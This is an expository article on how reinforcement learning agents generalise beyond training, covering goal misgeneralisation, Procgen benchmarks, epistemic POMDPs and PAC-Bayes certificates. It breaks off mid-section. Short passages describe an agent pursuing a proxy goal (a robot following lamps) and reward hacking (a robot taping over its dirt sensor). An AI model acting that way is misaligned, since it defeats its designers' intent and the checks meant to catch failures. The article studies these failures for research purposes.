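# How well reinforcement learning generalises to goals and situations outside its training, and what can be guaranteed

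## New situations, new goals and wrong goals: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act so as to collect numerical rewards. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and large language models. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. Training covers a limited set of environments and tasks, and people then use the agent outside them. The problem of generalisation is how far the agent's good behaviour carries over. A guarantee is a proved bound on the agent's performance that holds under stated assumptions.

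In an invented example, a cleaning robot works in an office building with eight rooms. Each morning someone names a room, and the robot has to drive there and clean it.

### States, actions, rewards and regret

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, which might include where the robot is, which doors are open and which room someone has named. The agent takes an action, such as driving forward or turning left. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. This move is called a transition. A reward function assigns a number to every transition, for instance 1 when the robot arrives in the named room and 0 otherwise. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, written π. Often the agent sees only part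 of the state, such as the one corridor in view of the robot's camera, and then the policy has to be based on observations instead.

One run of the task, from the naming of a room until the robot arrives or time runs out, is an episode. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise its return, which is the total reward of an episode with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

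Here r₀, r₁, ... are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A single reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, if the agent reaches it in 15 steps, and about 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting thus favours the shorter route, and it keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. Because transitions, and sometimes the policy itself, can be random, theorists compare policies by their expected return, V(π).

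A return of 0.84 means little until one knows what was achievable. If the room is 17 steps away it is perfect, and if the room is 15 steps away it is slightly wasteful. Regret corrects for this by measuring the shortfall from the best policy available:

regret(π) = max V(π′) − V(π), where the maximum runs over all policies π′.

The robot that takes 17 steps on a 15-step route has a regret of about 0.02, while a robot that never arrives has a regret of 0.86. These figures measure the shortfall of one finished policy, which is the sense of regret that matters for generalisation. Work on exploration often uses the word for a running total instead. In *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025), for example, regret is the total reward that a learner forgoes while learning.

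In the formal results, a goal is a reward function. "Clean room five" becomes the function that gives a reward of 1 on arrival in room five. This convention rests on what Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising expected cumulative reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. Murphy comments that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", which seems right. Still, the convention is convenient, and nearly all the theory uses it.

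### Levels, and two ways for a case to be unseen

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, complain that much research evaluated a policy in exactly the environment that had served for its training. Such a test cannot reveal anything about generalisation. For that one needs a family of environments, and the word for one member of the family is a level, borrowed from video games. For the robot, a level is one particular building with its floor plan, its furniture and a starting position. Kirk and colleagues model the family with a hidden parameter, the context, which stays fixed during an episode and picks out the level. Changing the context can change four things:

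- the states that occur (another floor plan);
- the transitions (a slippery floor);
- the observations (dim light on the camera);
- the reward function (another room to clean).

A distribution over levels gives each level a probability. The training distribution supplies levels during training, and the deployment distribution supplies the levels the agent meets in use. Averaging each level's expected return and regret over a distribution gives the expected return and regret across the family. The generalisation gap is the difference between average return in training and average return in testing. A small gap alone doesn't show that an agent performs well, since a robot that never leaves its charger does equally badly in both and has a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods by their test performance on specific problems instead.

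Suppose the manufacturer draws 200 floor plans at random from a catalogue of ten thousand offices and trains the robot on those. Another plan from the same catalogue is new to the robot but comes from the training distribution. Statistics is very useful here because the 200 plans are a fair sample of the plans the robot will encounter. A hospital, however, is out of distribution (OOD), so the sample of offices doesn't automatically provide information about it.

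Deployment can be out of distribution even if every level in it could have appeared in training, because the proportions of different types of level can change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of shift. Levels of some awkward type have a share α of the training distribution and a larger share β of the deployment distribution. The interesting case is α close to 0 and β close to 1, where these levels are so rare in training that a policy could fail on them and still have an excellent average there.

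Researchers call a test zero-shot when the agent gets no further training on the new task or environment before being scored. This is a demanding standard, and in practice a robot could often practise for a day in a new building. Kirk and colleagues concede this, but argue that solutions to the zero-shot problem would be a base for methods that do adapt.

### The new building, the ninth room and the lamp

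Three quite different things can go wrong when the cleaning robot leaves its training behind.

In **a new building**, the robot's task is still to reach the named room, but the corridors are different. This tests whether the robot learned to find its way in general or only on the floor plans it was trained on.

Suppose a robot trained to clean eight rooms is told to clean a newly opened ninth room in the same building. Its reward function is now one that never occurred in training. An agent that takes instructions has a goal-conditioned policy, which chooses actions based on both the state and a description of the goal. Whether the robot can handle the new goal depends largely on the form of that description. If goals are given as map coordinates, the ninth room is a new point in a familiar space, and a robot that can drive to eight points may well manage another. If they are given as arbitrary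 labels, training doesn't determine which room the ninth label refers to. Some methods try to prepare one agent for any reward function.

In every training episode, the lamp was on in the room due for cleaning, because whoever named the room also switched on its light. The goals "go to the named room" and "go where the lamp is lit" therefore required the same driving, and the robot learned the second. Nobody could notice this until someone named room two and left the light on in room six. The robot drove to room six by the shortest route, avoiding every chair.

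In this example, the designer wants the agent to go to the named room, so that is the intended goal. Going to the lit lamp is a proxy goal, which is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The learned goal is whichever goal best describes what the trained agent does, both in training and outside it.

The new building and the ninth room mainly test competence. If the robot gets stuck in a stairwell, or spins in place on hearing an unfamiliar instruction, it is no longer acting competently towards any goal. This is called a capability failure. In the lamp example, the robot is competent but has learned the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) treats goal misgeneralisation as one case of the wider problem of predicting,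 from an agent's training history, which goal it will pursue in places it has never seen.

Definitions of goal misgeneralisation differ on borderline cases. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, require that the agent earn little reward in the new environment while still acting in a goal-directed way. They count an agent as goal-directed if its movements are more probable on the assumption that it is maximising some reward function than on the assumption that it is a mechanism following fixed rules. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. If room two now lies behind a step that the robot cannot climb, its trip to room six would not count under their definition. They also say that the agent needs no inner representation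 of a goal or desire for it, as long as its behaviour amounts to performing some task well. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the strictest definition, which requires the agent to act optimally for the designer's objective on every training distribution. On the new distributions, it must act optimally for some other objective and score very badly on the designer's.

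Regret does not distinguish between these failures. If room two is 15 steps away, a robot stuck in a stairwell and a robot polishing room six both have a regret of 0.86. However, Langosco and colleagues point out that an incompetent agent brings only the risk of accidents, whereas an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. This is a small worry for a cleaning robot, but it grows with the agent's abilities.

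The categories also overlap somewhat. A robot told to clean room nine might drive smoothly to room eight instead, which one could fairly call a wrong goal. The lamp problem may also first appear in a new building, where the lights run on a timer. The distinction is still useful because more driving practice would help the robot in the stairwell but not the one that follows lamps.

### A wrong reward function and a wrong learned goal

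The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the goal that a developer or user gives the system is an imperfect proxy for what they intended, from goal misgeneralisation, where the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. An example of misspecification is a robot that is rewarded whenever its dirt sensor reads zero, and that ends up driving around with tape over the sensor. The robot is maximising exactly the function it was given, and the repair is to write a better function. The lamp-following robot is an example of misgeneralisation. Its reward function can't be improved in this way because it was already right, rewarding the robot in every episode for reaching the named room and for nothing else.

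If a careless designer had actually rewarded the robot for reaching the lit room, the rewards in training would have been identical as long as the lamp was always on in the named room. A correct and an incorrect reward function can therefore give the same rewards throughout training and differ only in episodes that never took place. The natural fix is to add such episodes, with the light on in the wrong room, but this helps only if the reward function is also correct there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, and admit that in practice reward functions may be wrong in just such corner cases.

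### The parts of a guarantee

Any guarantee about a trained agent must specify what quantity it bounds, for which situations, with what confidence, and under which assumptions. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) proves such a guarantee for robot controllers. It bounds a controller's expected cost, where cost is a score of failure between 0 and 1, in new environments from the same distribution as the training environments. The bound holds with confidence at least 1 − δ, for a small δ that the designer picks. It assumes that such a distribution exists, that the training environments are independent draws from it, and that the designer can compute the controller's cost in each of them, by simulation or by running the hardware.

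Suppose a certificate of this kind, based on the 200 floor plans, puts the cleaning robot's expected failure rate at no more than 10%, with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01). The 10% limit applies to the average over offices, so the robot may fail on every visit to one office in ten. The 99% applies to the random draw of the 200 plans, not to any particular visit. If the manufacturer repeated the whole procedure many times, drawing new plans each time, no more than about one certificate in a hundred would be false.

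The certificate does not cover the hospital. Majumdar and colleagues can extend their bound to a different deployment distribution only by assuming a known limit on its distance from the training distribution. The measure of distance they work out in detail, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite if deployment includes buildings that the training distribution could never produce. Some assumption of this sort seems unavoidable. Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove anything about performance from the structure of a family of levels alone. They offer no proof, but the difficulty is that a new building could have doors that open only after a secret sequence of turns, which no amount of practice in ordinary offices would reveal.

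The robot's three problems involve different sets of situations, so a guarantee for one need not cover the others. A bound on its failure rate in new office plans, for the eight familiar instructions, doesn't cover an instruction to go to the ninth room. A proof that the robot can reach any room on instruction in a fixed building depends on that building's transitions, so it doesn't carry over to another building. The lamp problem is the most awkward. If the lamp is on in the named room in every office in the catalogue, a robot that follows lamps instead of instructions can validly earn the manufacturer's certificate, perhaps with a failure rate near zero.

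A bound on the intended return would rule out lamp-following if it also held tightly in distinguishing levels, where a robot that pursues the proxy goal scores badly on the intended one. The bound could be stated without reference to lamps, because a robot that drives to the wrong room gets no reward, whatever its reason for going there. But a designer who has never thought about lamps does not know which levels are distinguishing, and may have none of them in the catalogue.

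## Training on many levels and meeting new ones

The manufacturer who trains a cleaning robot on 200 randomly drawn floor plans is using the most common way to make an agent generalise. Before each episode, a program draws a level at random from a fixed distribution, and training raises the policy's average return over the levels drawn. Roboticists call this domain randomisation, particularly when the program varies simulator settings such as friction or lighting. According to Kirk and colleagues, a wide range of simulated conditions is more likely to come close to the real ones. They think the method works best when the designer knows in advance what will vary.

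Most experiments draw their test levels from the same distribution as the training levels, which is an easier test than moving from simulation to reality. The generalisation gap in these experiments therefore mainly measures how far the agent has memorised its training levels.

### CoinRun and Procgen

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a video game called CoinRun to measure this gap. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. They trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, for 256 million time steps each. They then ran a similar experiment with mazes. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents using IMPALA, a widely used network for processing images, solved.

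| Training levels | CoinRun: training levels | CoinRun: new levels | Mazes: training levels | Mazes: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of the new ones. Training on more levels closed the gap. Agents trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels solved nearly 98% of new ones, but it took 64,000 training mazes to do as well on new mazes. Training scores alone would not have shown how agents would do on new levels. Scores on new CoinRun levels also can't show whether an agent is seeking the coin or just running right, because the coin is always at the far right. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin,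 agents ran past it.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to Procgen, a suite of 16 games. A program generates the layout, graphics and enemies of each level from a random number, the seed. In the standard test, an agent trains on 500 hard levels or 200 easy ones and is then scored on the full distribution of levels. Agents overfitted strongly in most games, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games the *training* score also rose once the set of levels was large enough. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to an accidental curriculum, in which skills from some levels help with others.

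In another experiment, the agents trained on the same levels in the same order in every episode, much as in older Atari benchmarks. They got through the first several levels competently, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### Gains in 2025 and 2026, and a missing baseline

Some recent gains on Procgen came from changing how the network processes images. IMPALA unrolls its final grid of image features into one long list, and most of its weights are in the layer that takes this list as input. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, instead averaged each feature over the whole image. Their largest network scored 17% higher than IMPALA on new levels, with 35% fewer weights. On the easy games the two networks did almost equally well in training, so the gain there was mostly in generalisation. Trumpp,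 Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, then rendered the games at up to 112 by 112 pixels instead of the usual 64 by 64. With each network at its best setting, the averaging network beat IMPALA by 28%. The benefit was largest in games where small or distant objects matter.

These improvements are substantial, but they are limited to perception. The agents still train to maximise average return on a few hundred levels, and the results include no bound on performance in new levels.

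A score on new levels is also hard to interpret without knowing what random play would score. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares trained agents with random button presses on the same levels. The clearest case is Heist, a maze game with locks and keys that gives a reward of 10 for a completed level and 0 otherwise. After 25 million steps of training on 200 levels, agents averaged 6.94 on those levels, where random play averaged 3.54. On new levels they averaged 3.00 and random play averaged 3.15. The agents therefore showed no measurable transfer, although the 3.00 alone could suggest that they had learned to solve 30% of new levels. Keshari used a modest amount of compute and a single algorithm, so the result is only weak evidence about what the best agents could do on Heist.

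A trained policy usually assigns a probability to each action, and the researcher can either draw an action from these probabilities or always take the most likely one. In the same experiments, drawing actions in Miner, a digging game, scored 5.93 on new levels, while always taking the most likely action scored 0.60, below the 1.17 for random play. Keshari suggests, without having isolated the cause, that always taking the most likely action can repeat a failing sequence of moves forever, whereas random play would eventually break out of it.

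### What a purely procedural benchmark cannot test

Kirk and colleagues have doubts about relying on generators like Procgen's, because a researcher controls only the seeds, and therefore only how many levels the agent trains on. If the agent does badly on new levels, it takes a lot of extra work to find out whether unfamiliar colours, narrower passages or more enemies were to blame. They recommend environments in which a program generates the detail but the researcher sets the important factors directly.

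Researchers who directly control factors such as friction and gravity can separate easy generalisation from hard. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and varies gravity over the same range with friction fixed at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way, while a test with friction at 0.2 falls outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to handle values outside that range. They think it would need prior knowledge, strong built-in assumptions about the variation, or adaptation during the episode.

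They also call for tests that vary the reward function. Of the 52 environments in their survey, 39 varied the states that occur, such as the layout, and 19 varied the reward, but none varied the reward alone. This makes wrong goals hard to study, because when the layout changes too, researchers cannot tell from a low score whether the agent pursued the wrong goal or was unable to achieve the right one. Such tests are difficult to design partly because the designer has to decide how to tell the agent what the new goal is.

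### Why the best policy in training can be a poor one elsewhere

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that when an agent trains on a limited set of levels, the objective itself is wrong, even if the new levels come from the same distribution. On their account, RL differs in this way from ordinary image classification, where enough training examples and a good network suffice.

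They imagine a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can peek through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. It can also follow a hand-drawn map, which always works if the robot reads it correctly. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. If it then reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would have found the otters more often by peeking.

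Ghosh and colleagues tested agents on a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and must pick which of ten categories it belongs to. It loses one point for a wrong guess and guesses again, up to 20 times; a right guess ends the episode. They trained one agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm. It learned to give one fixed answer per picture, which is optimal on the training pictures. When it misclassified a new picture, it kept giving the same wrong answer. They compared it with one agent that guessed at random after a first failure and another that worked down the categories from most to least likely. All three did equally well in training, but both alternatives did better than the DQN agent on new pictures.

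In an invented example, the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures, and the stubborn agent loses 20 points on each of the rest, or 2 points per picture on average. An agent that works through the categories loses at most 9 points on each picture it misreads, or at most 0.9 points per picture on average.

Nothing is hidden in this game, in the sense that the picture determines the answer. But many ways of labelling pictures fit all 10,000 training examples and disagree about a new one, and the agent cannot see which of them is correct. Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a formal model:

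1. A prior gives a probability to every environment M that the agent might be in. (M stands for a whole family of levels, including how they behave and what they reward.)
2. The training data D rule out some environments and make others more likely, which gives a posterior distribution P(M | D).
3. At the start of a test episode, chance draws one M from the posterior. It stays fixed until the episode ends.
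4. The agent sees the ordinary state at each step but never sees M.

A decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one the epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part reflects the agent's lack of knowledge. They prove that a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in this model:

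expected test return of π = average of V_M(π) over M drawn from P(M | D).

The equation holds if the true environment is drawn from the prior. Nobody can check that for a real application, so the result is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee.

In a POMDP, the best policy usually remembers what has happened so far, as the agent that eliminates categories does. Without memory, the best policy is often random. In the guessing game with no discounting, it should guess each category with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. If only two categories are plausible, at 80% and 20%, it should guess the more likely category two-thirds of the time and the other one-third of the time.

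The best policy may even consist of actions that are suboptimal in every possible environment. Suppose there are two equally likely environments. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first and −2 in the second, another does the reverse, and waiting gives 0. The first two actions each average −0.5 per step, so a memoryless agent should wait, even though waiting is not the best action in either environment.

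More randomness does not always help. Ghosh and colleagues construct cases in which an agent should hesitate in some states and act decisively in others, and any policy that is random everywhere does almost as badly as pure chance. Still, their model fits two of the earlier observations. In CoinRun, adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout. In Miner, the agents that did worse than chance were the ones forced to commit to a single action.

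Computing the true posterior for a video game is infeasible. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with a method called LEEP, which trains four policies, each on its own random resample of the training levels. A penalty discourages each policy from differing from a combined policy, which gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. An action can therefore keep a substantial probability in the combined policy even if only one of the four assigns it a high probability.

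Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games known for large gaps between training and test scores, using 200 training levels in each. On new levels, LEEP beat PPO, the usual training algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. The gap shrank in all four games. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO got worse on new levels as training went on and ended below its untrained starting policy, which did not happen with LEEP. Four policies trained without the penalty gave a smaller improvement. The theorem behind LEEP assumes an exact solution to a difficult optimisation problem and covers only the approximate posterior, an approximation that Ghosh and colleagues themselves call crude. The evidence for LEEP's gains on Procgen is therefore experimental.

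### How similar environments have to be

Perhaps a policy that works in one environment will carry over if the others are similar enough. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, ask what "similar enough" would have to mean. In their setting all environments share the same states and actions, an episode lasts H steps, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. Let ξ_r be the largest difference between two environments in the reward for the same action in the same state, and let ξ_tr be the largest difference in their transition probabilities. A classical result called the Simulation Lemma then bounds how much the value of any policy can change:

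|V₁(π) − V₂(π)| ≤ H(ξ_r + ξ_tr).

For example, when episodes last 100 steps and transitions are identical, a reward difference of at most 0.0001 between environments changes no policy's value by more than 0.01, and training in one environment is enough. If rewards differ by 0.01, the bound is 1, which is useless because all values lie between 0 and 1.

Malik and colleagues therefore add a second requirement. **Weak Proximity** holds if the environments are similar in the above sense and a single policy comes within α of the best achievable value from the start state in every environment. They also assume that each environment is easy to solve on its own and that the learner can try any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

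Even a shared optimal policy does not make learning efficient in the worst case. In one family of environments, the transitions are identical and deterministic, the rewards differ by order 1/H, and a single policy is exactly optimal in every environment (α = 0). Any algorithm still needs a number of trials of order min(|A|^H, 2^d) to have an even chance of finding a policy whose average value is within 1/4 of that of the best linear policy, where |A| is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action.

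The construction is a branching tree. With two actions and 50 steps, it has 2⁵⁰ routes (about a quadrillion). A good route through any single environment is easy to find, but it may not work in the others. Small differences in reward between the environments are enough to make the route that works in all of them hard to find. The same happens when the rewards are identical and the transitions differ by about 1/H.

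**Strong Proximity** requires the shared policy to be near-optimal from every state, including states the policy would never visit itself. Malik and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm exists if the environments also share deterministic transitions. To choose each action, the algorithm samples many environments and tries every action in each, adding the immediate reward to an estimate of the best return available afterwards. It keeps the action with the highest average total across the environments.

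This needs Strong Proximity because the average can be misleading. Suppose a left turn takes the cleaning robot into a hall from which it can earn full reward in every building, but through a different door in each, and the robot cannot tell which building it is in. The left turn gets a perfect average, yet no single policy can collect the full reward in every building. Strong Proximity rules out such halls, because the shared policy would have to do well from there too.

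With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy's average value falls short of the best possible by no more than

ε + 3αH + 3βH,

where β is the error in the estimates of future return and ε is a tolerance that the user picks. The algorithm samples (H²/ε²) log(2H|A|/δ) environments per step. For 50 steps, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to about two million environments for each step. This is a lot, though far fewer than a quadrillion. The error terms are a more serious restriction. With 50 steps and α = 0.01, the term 3αH is already 1.5 and the guarantee is empty, so the shared policy has to be very close to perfect from everywhere. On the other hand, ξ_r does not appear in the bound. Rewards may differ as much as they like, provided that one policy suits them all.

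Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result covers a toy setting. Their negative result concerns the worst case, and ordinary tasks can be much easier. CoinRun, for example, took only thousands of levels to master, and its screen shows the agent a good deal about which level it is in. But the negative result does show that similar physics and rewards across environments are not enough in general for generalisation. It seems to matter more that the same actions are best in each environment, even after the agent has strayed from the best route.

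The best action in a given state can differ completely between environments. In *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues study an agent that has to reach a target whose location changes between episodes. If the possible target areas overlap, an agent that does not know the current target can head for the overlap and do nearly as well as one that does. If they lie in different directions, its average performance can be arbitrarily poor by comparison, because it must take the same action in the same state wherever the target is. Similarly, training in more buildings would not help a cleaning robot that could not receive its instructions, because it would still have to try the eight rooms one after another.

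## Statistical certificates for unseen environments and requirements

Malik and colleagues proved a lower bound showing that finding one policy that works in many environments can take an enormous number of trials. Checking a finished policy is far easier. The cleaning robot's manufacturer can freeze the robot's policy, sample floor plans not used in training, and count how often the robot fails on them.

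### What a thousand successful tests establish

Suppose the frozen policy has a probability p of failing in a level drawn at random from the distribution. The chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent draws is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.3% and smaller when p is larger. A policy with no failures in 1,000 fresh levels therefore has a failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The size of the neural network does not matter, because the calculation uses only the test results.

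A few failures raise the bound but don't make it useless. If a policy fails ten of 1,000 levels, a standard inequality set out in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) puts its failure rate below about 2%. This calculation assumes that the manufacturer chose the policy before seeing the results. If it tries 50 policies on the same 1,000 levels and keeps one that never failed, that policy may just have been lucky. The manufacturer can correct for this by allowing each policy only a fiftieth of the 5% chance of error, which raises the bound for a policy with no failures to about 0.7%.

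*CORE-RL* (2026) applies this kind of test to policies that an evaluator buys from a vendor and cannot look inside. The evaluator writes a separate reward function for each performance indicator, such as task completion or safety violations, and obtains a lower bound on the policy's average score. The evaluator can thus score what people want, even if the vendor trained the policy on different rewards.

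*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the probability that a policy reaches a chosen level of performance on the next unseen task from the same distribution, rather than its average performance. Such a certificate might guarantee, with 99% confidence, that the robot reaches nine rooms out of ten in at least 95% of new buildings.

### When deployment differs from the test

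Let D be the distribution that supplied the test levels and D′ the deployment distribution. Suppose that no level is more than w times as likely under D′ as under D. The failure rate is the total probability of the levels in which the policy fails, and each of these probabilities grows by a factor of at most w. Hence

failure rate under D′ ≤ w × failure rate under D.

If deployment makes some situations up to 100 times more likely, the bound of 0.3% rises to 30%. Bringing it back to 0.3% would take about 100,000 successful tests. A robot can pass every test and still fail nearly as often as the larger bound allows. Suppose a robot follows lamps, and the lamp is on in the wrong room in one test level out of 400 but in one deployment level out of four. The robot has an 8% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, yet it will fail in a quarter of its deployments.

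If deployment includes situations that D could never produce, such as hospitals, no finite w exists, so the tests give no bound. If the manufacturer knew from a source other than the tests that hospitals make up at most 2% of deployments, it could count every hospital as a failure and apply the formula to the rest.

When the manufacturer knows how the proportions have changed, it can reweight its test results to match. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tried this on a system that either answers a user's request or abstains. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of requests, only 75.3% of the system's accepted answers were correct. Exact reweighting restored the figure to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting could not help when the requests looked the same but the correct responses had changed, because the ratios used for reweighting do not reflect that change.

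Robot experiments in *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) illustrate how quickly a bound can fail. The robot used a calibrated rule to decide when to refuse to act, with a target violation rate of at most 5%. The median rate stayed under 5% when the researchers changed the set of objects, but the rate rose to 5.4% when a parameter σ was just outside the range used for calibration, and to 11.2% further out.

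### PAC-Bayes bounds

Setting aside 1,000 environments for a final test is expensive if each is a real building or a detailed simulation. PAC-Bayes bounds can instead certify a policy using its training environments. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) explains that an algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC (probably approximately correct) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its policy comes within ε of the best possible return after a stated number of episodes. Many such results concern a single environment, and their guarantees don't extend to others. For example, learning in an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

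The bound that Majumdar and colleagues prove in *PAC-Bayes Control* does extend to new environments from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the N training environments,

C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ].

The terms are as follows:

- C_D(P) is the expected cost in a new environment, which nobody can observe directly. If a failure costs 1 and a success 0, it is the failure rate.
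- C_S(P) is the average cost in the training environments.
- P₀, the prior, is a probability distribution over policies that the engineer fixes before seeing any training environment.
- P, the posterior, is the distribution over policies that comes out of training. The robot draws its policy at random from P.
- KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved P away from the prior. It is zero if P = P₀ and grows as P concentrates on policies to which P₀ gave little probability.
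- ln(2√N/δ) is the price of confidence. It grows slowly as δ shrinks.

The prior need not be accurate in any sense. A bad one leaves the bound valid but makes it loose.

Suppose the engineer starts with 50 candidate policies, gives each the same prior probability, and selects one policy by training in 1,000 environments. The divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. For δ = 0.01, the confidence term is about 8.8, so the square root is √(12.7/2000), or about 0.08. A policy that failed in 5% of the training environments would get a certified failure rate of 13%.

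A sharper version of the bound helps most when failures are rare. For a policy with no failures in training, it gives a bound of 1.3% instead of 8%. Majumdar and colleagues choose P by minimising the right-hand side of the simple version, then use the sharper one to compute the final certificate.

### Certified and measured success

Majumdar and colleagues describe their work as the first attempt to give guarantees of this kind for learned controllers of robots with complicated dynamics and rich sensors. They tested it on a simulated vehicle that steers around cylinders, a simulated arm that picks up unfamiliar objects, and a small real drone. All the certificates in the table have 99% confidence.

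| Task | Training environments | Certified success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 50 candidate policies | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Vehicle, 50 candidate policies | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Vehicle, 50 candidate policies | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Vehicle, continuous range of policies | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Grasping with a neural network | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

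With more training environments, the vehicle's certificate rose towards the measured rate, while the vehicle's performance barely improved. The grasping certificate was looser, even though the researchers kept most of a pretrained image network fixed and learned a distribution only over the weights of the last layers. The divergence penalty also improved performance a little. The same network grasped 82.0% of new objects when trained with the penalty and 78.0% when trained without it.

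The drone's certificate is less solid than the others. Training took place in simulation, so the 88.6% applies to simulated obstacle courses, while the 20 flights were real. The flights are consistent with the certificate but too few to confirm it, because by the inequality above, two failures in 20 rule out only failure rates above about a third.

Majumdar and colleagues' extension to shifted distributions needs a known limit B on the divergence KL(D′‖D). To test it, they trained the vehicle mostly among thin cylinders and then had it drive among thicker ones, with B = 0.0819. After training in 5,000 environments, the vehicle had a certified success rate of 80.3% and a measured rate of 91.8%. A vehicle trained in the ordinary way had a certificate of 93.0% for the thin cylinders, so even a modest allowance for shift lowers the certificate considerably. More data would not help much, because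 even if the failure rate among thin cylinders were known exactly, the certificate for the shifted distribution could not rise much above 83%.

A shift of this size can multiply a small failure rate by a larger factor. By the same calculation, it could raise a failure rate of 0.3% to about 4.5%. That is still much lower than the 30% from the likelihood-ratio argument, because the divergence limits the shift as a whole, while w limits it only level by level. The researchers knew the size of the shift because they had generated both sets of cylinders.

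### Certificates for actor-critic agents

Many current agents use actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the return that will follow. Two recent papers present certificates for these methods. The generalisation claimed in their titles or abstracts is to new episodes in the training environment, not to new environments.

The difficulty that Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026) tackle in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* is that successive states within an episode depend on one another, whereas the usual bounds assume independent data. Their bound on expected return includes the mixing time τ, which is roughly the number of steps until the agent's current state no longer depends on where it started. For T episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and R, the certified return lies below the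 measured return by

√[ R² · (1 − γ²ᴴ)/(T(1 − γ²)) · τ · (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(√2/δ)) ].

The method computes this certificate repeatedly during training and uses it to guide the agent. In tests on four simulated walking and running robots, the certificates became tighter as training went on, and the agents performed about as well as those trained with the ordinary version of the algorithm.

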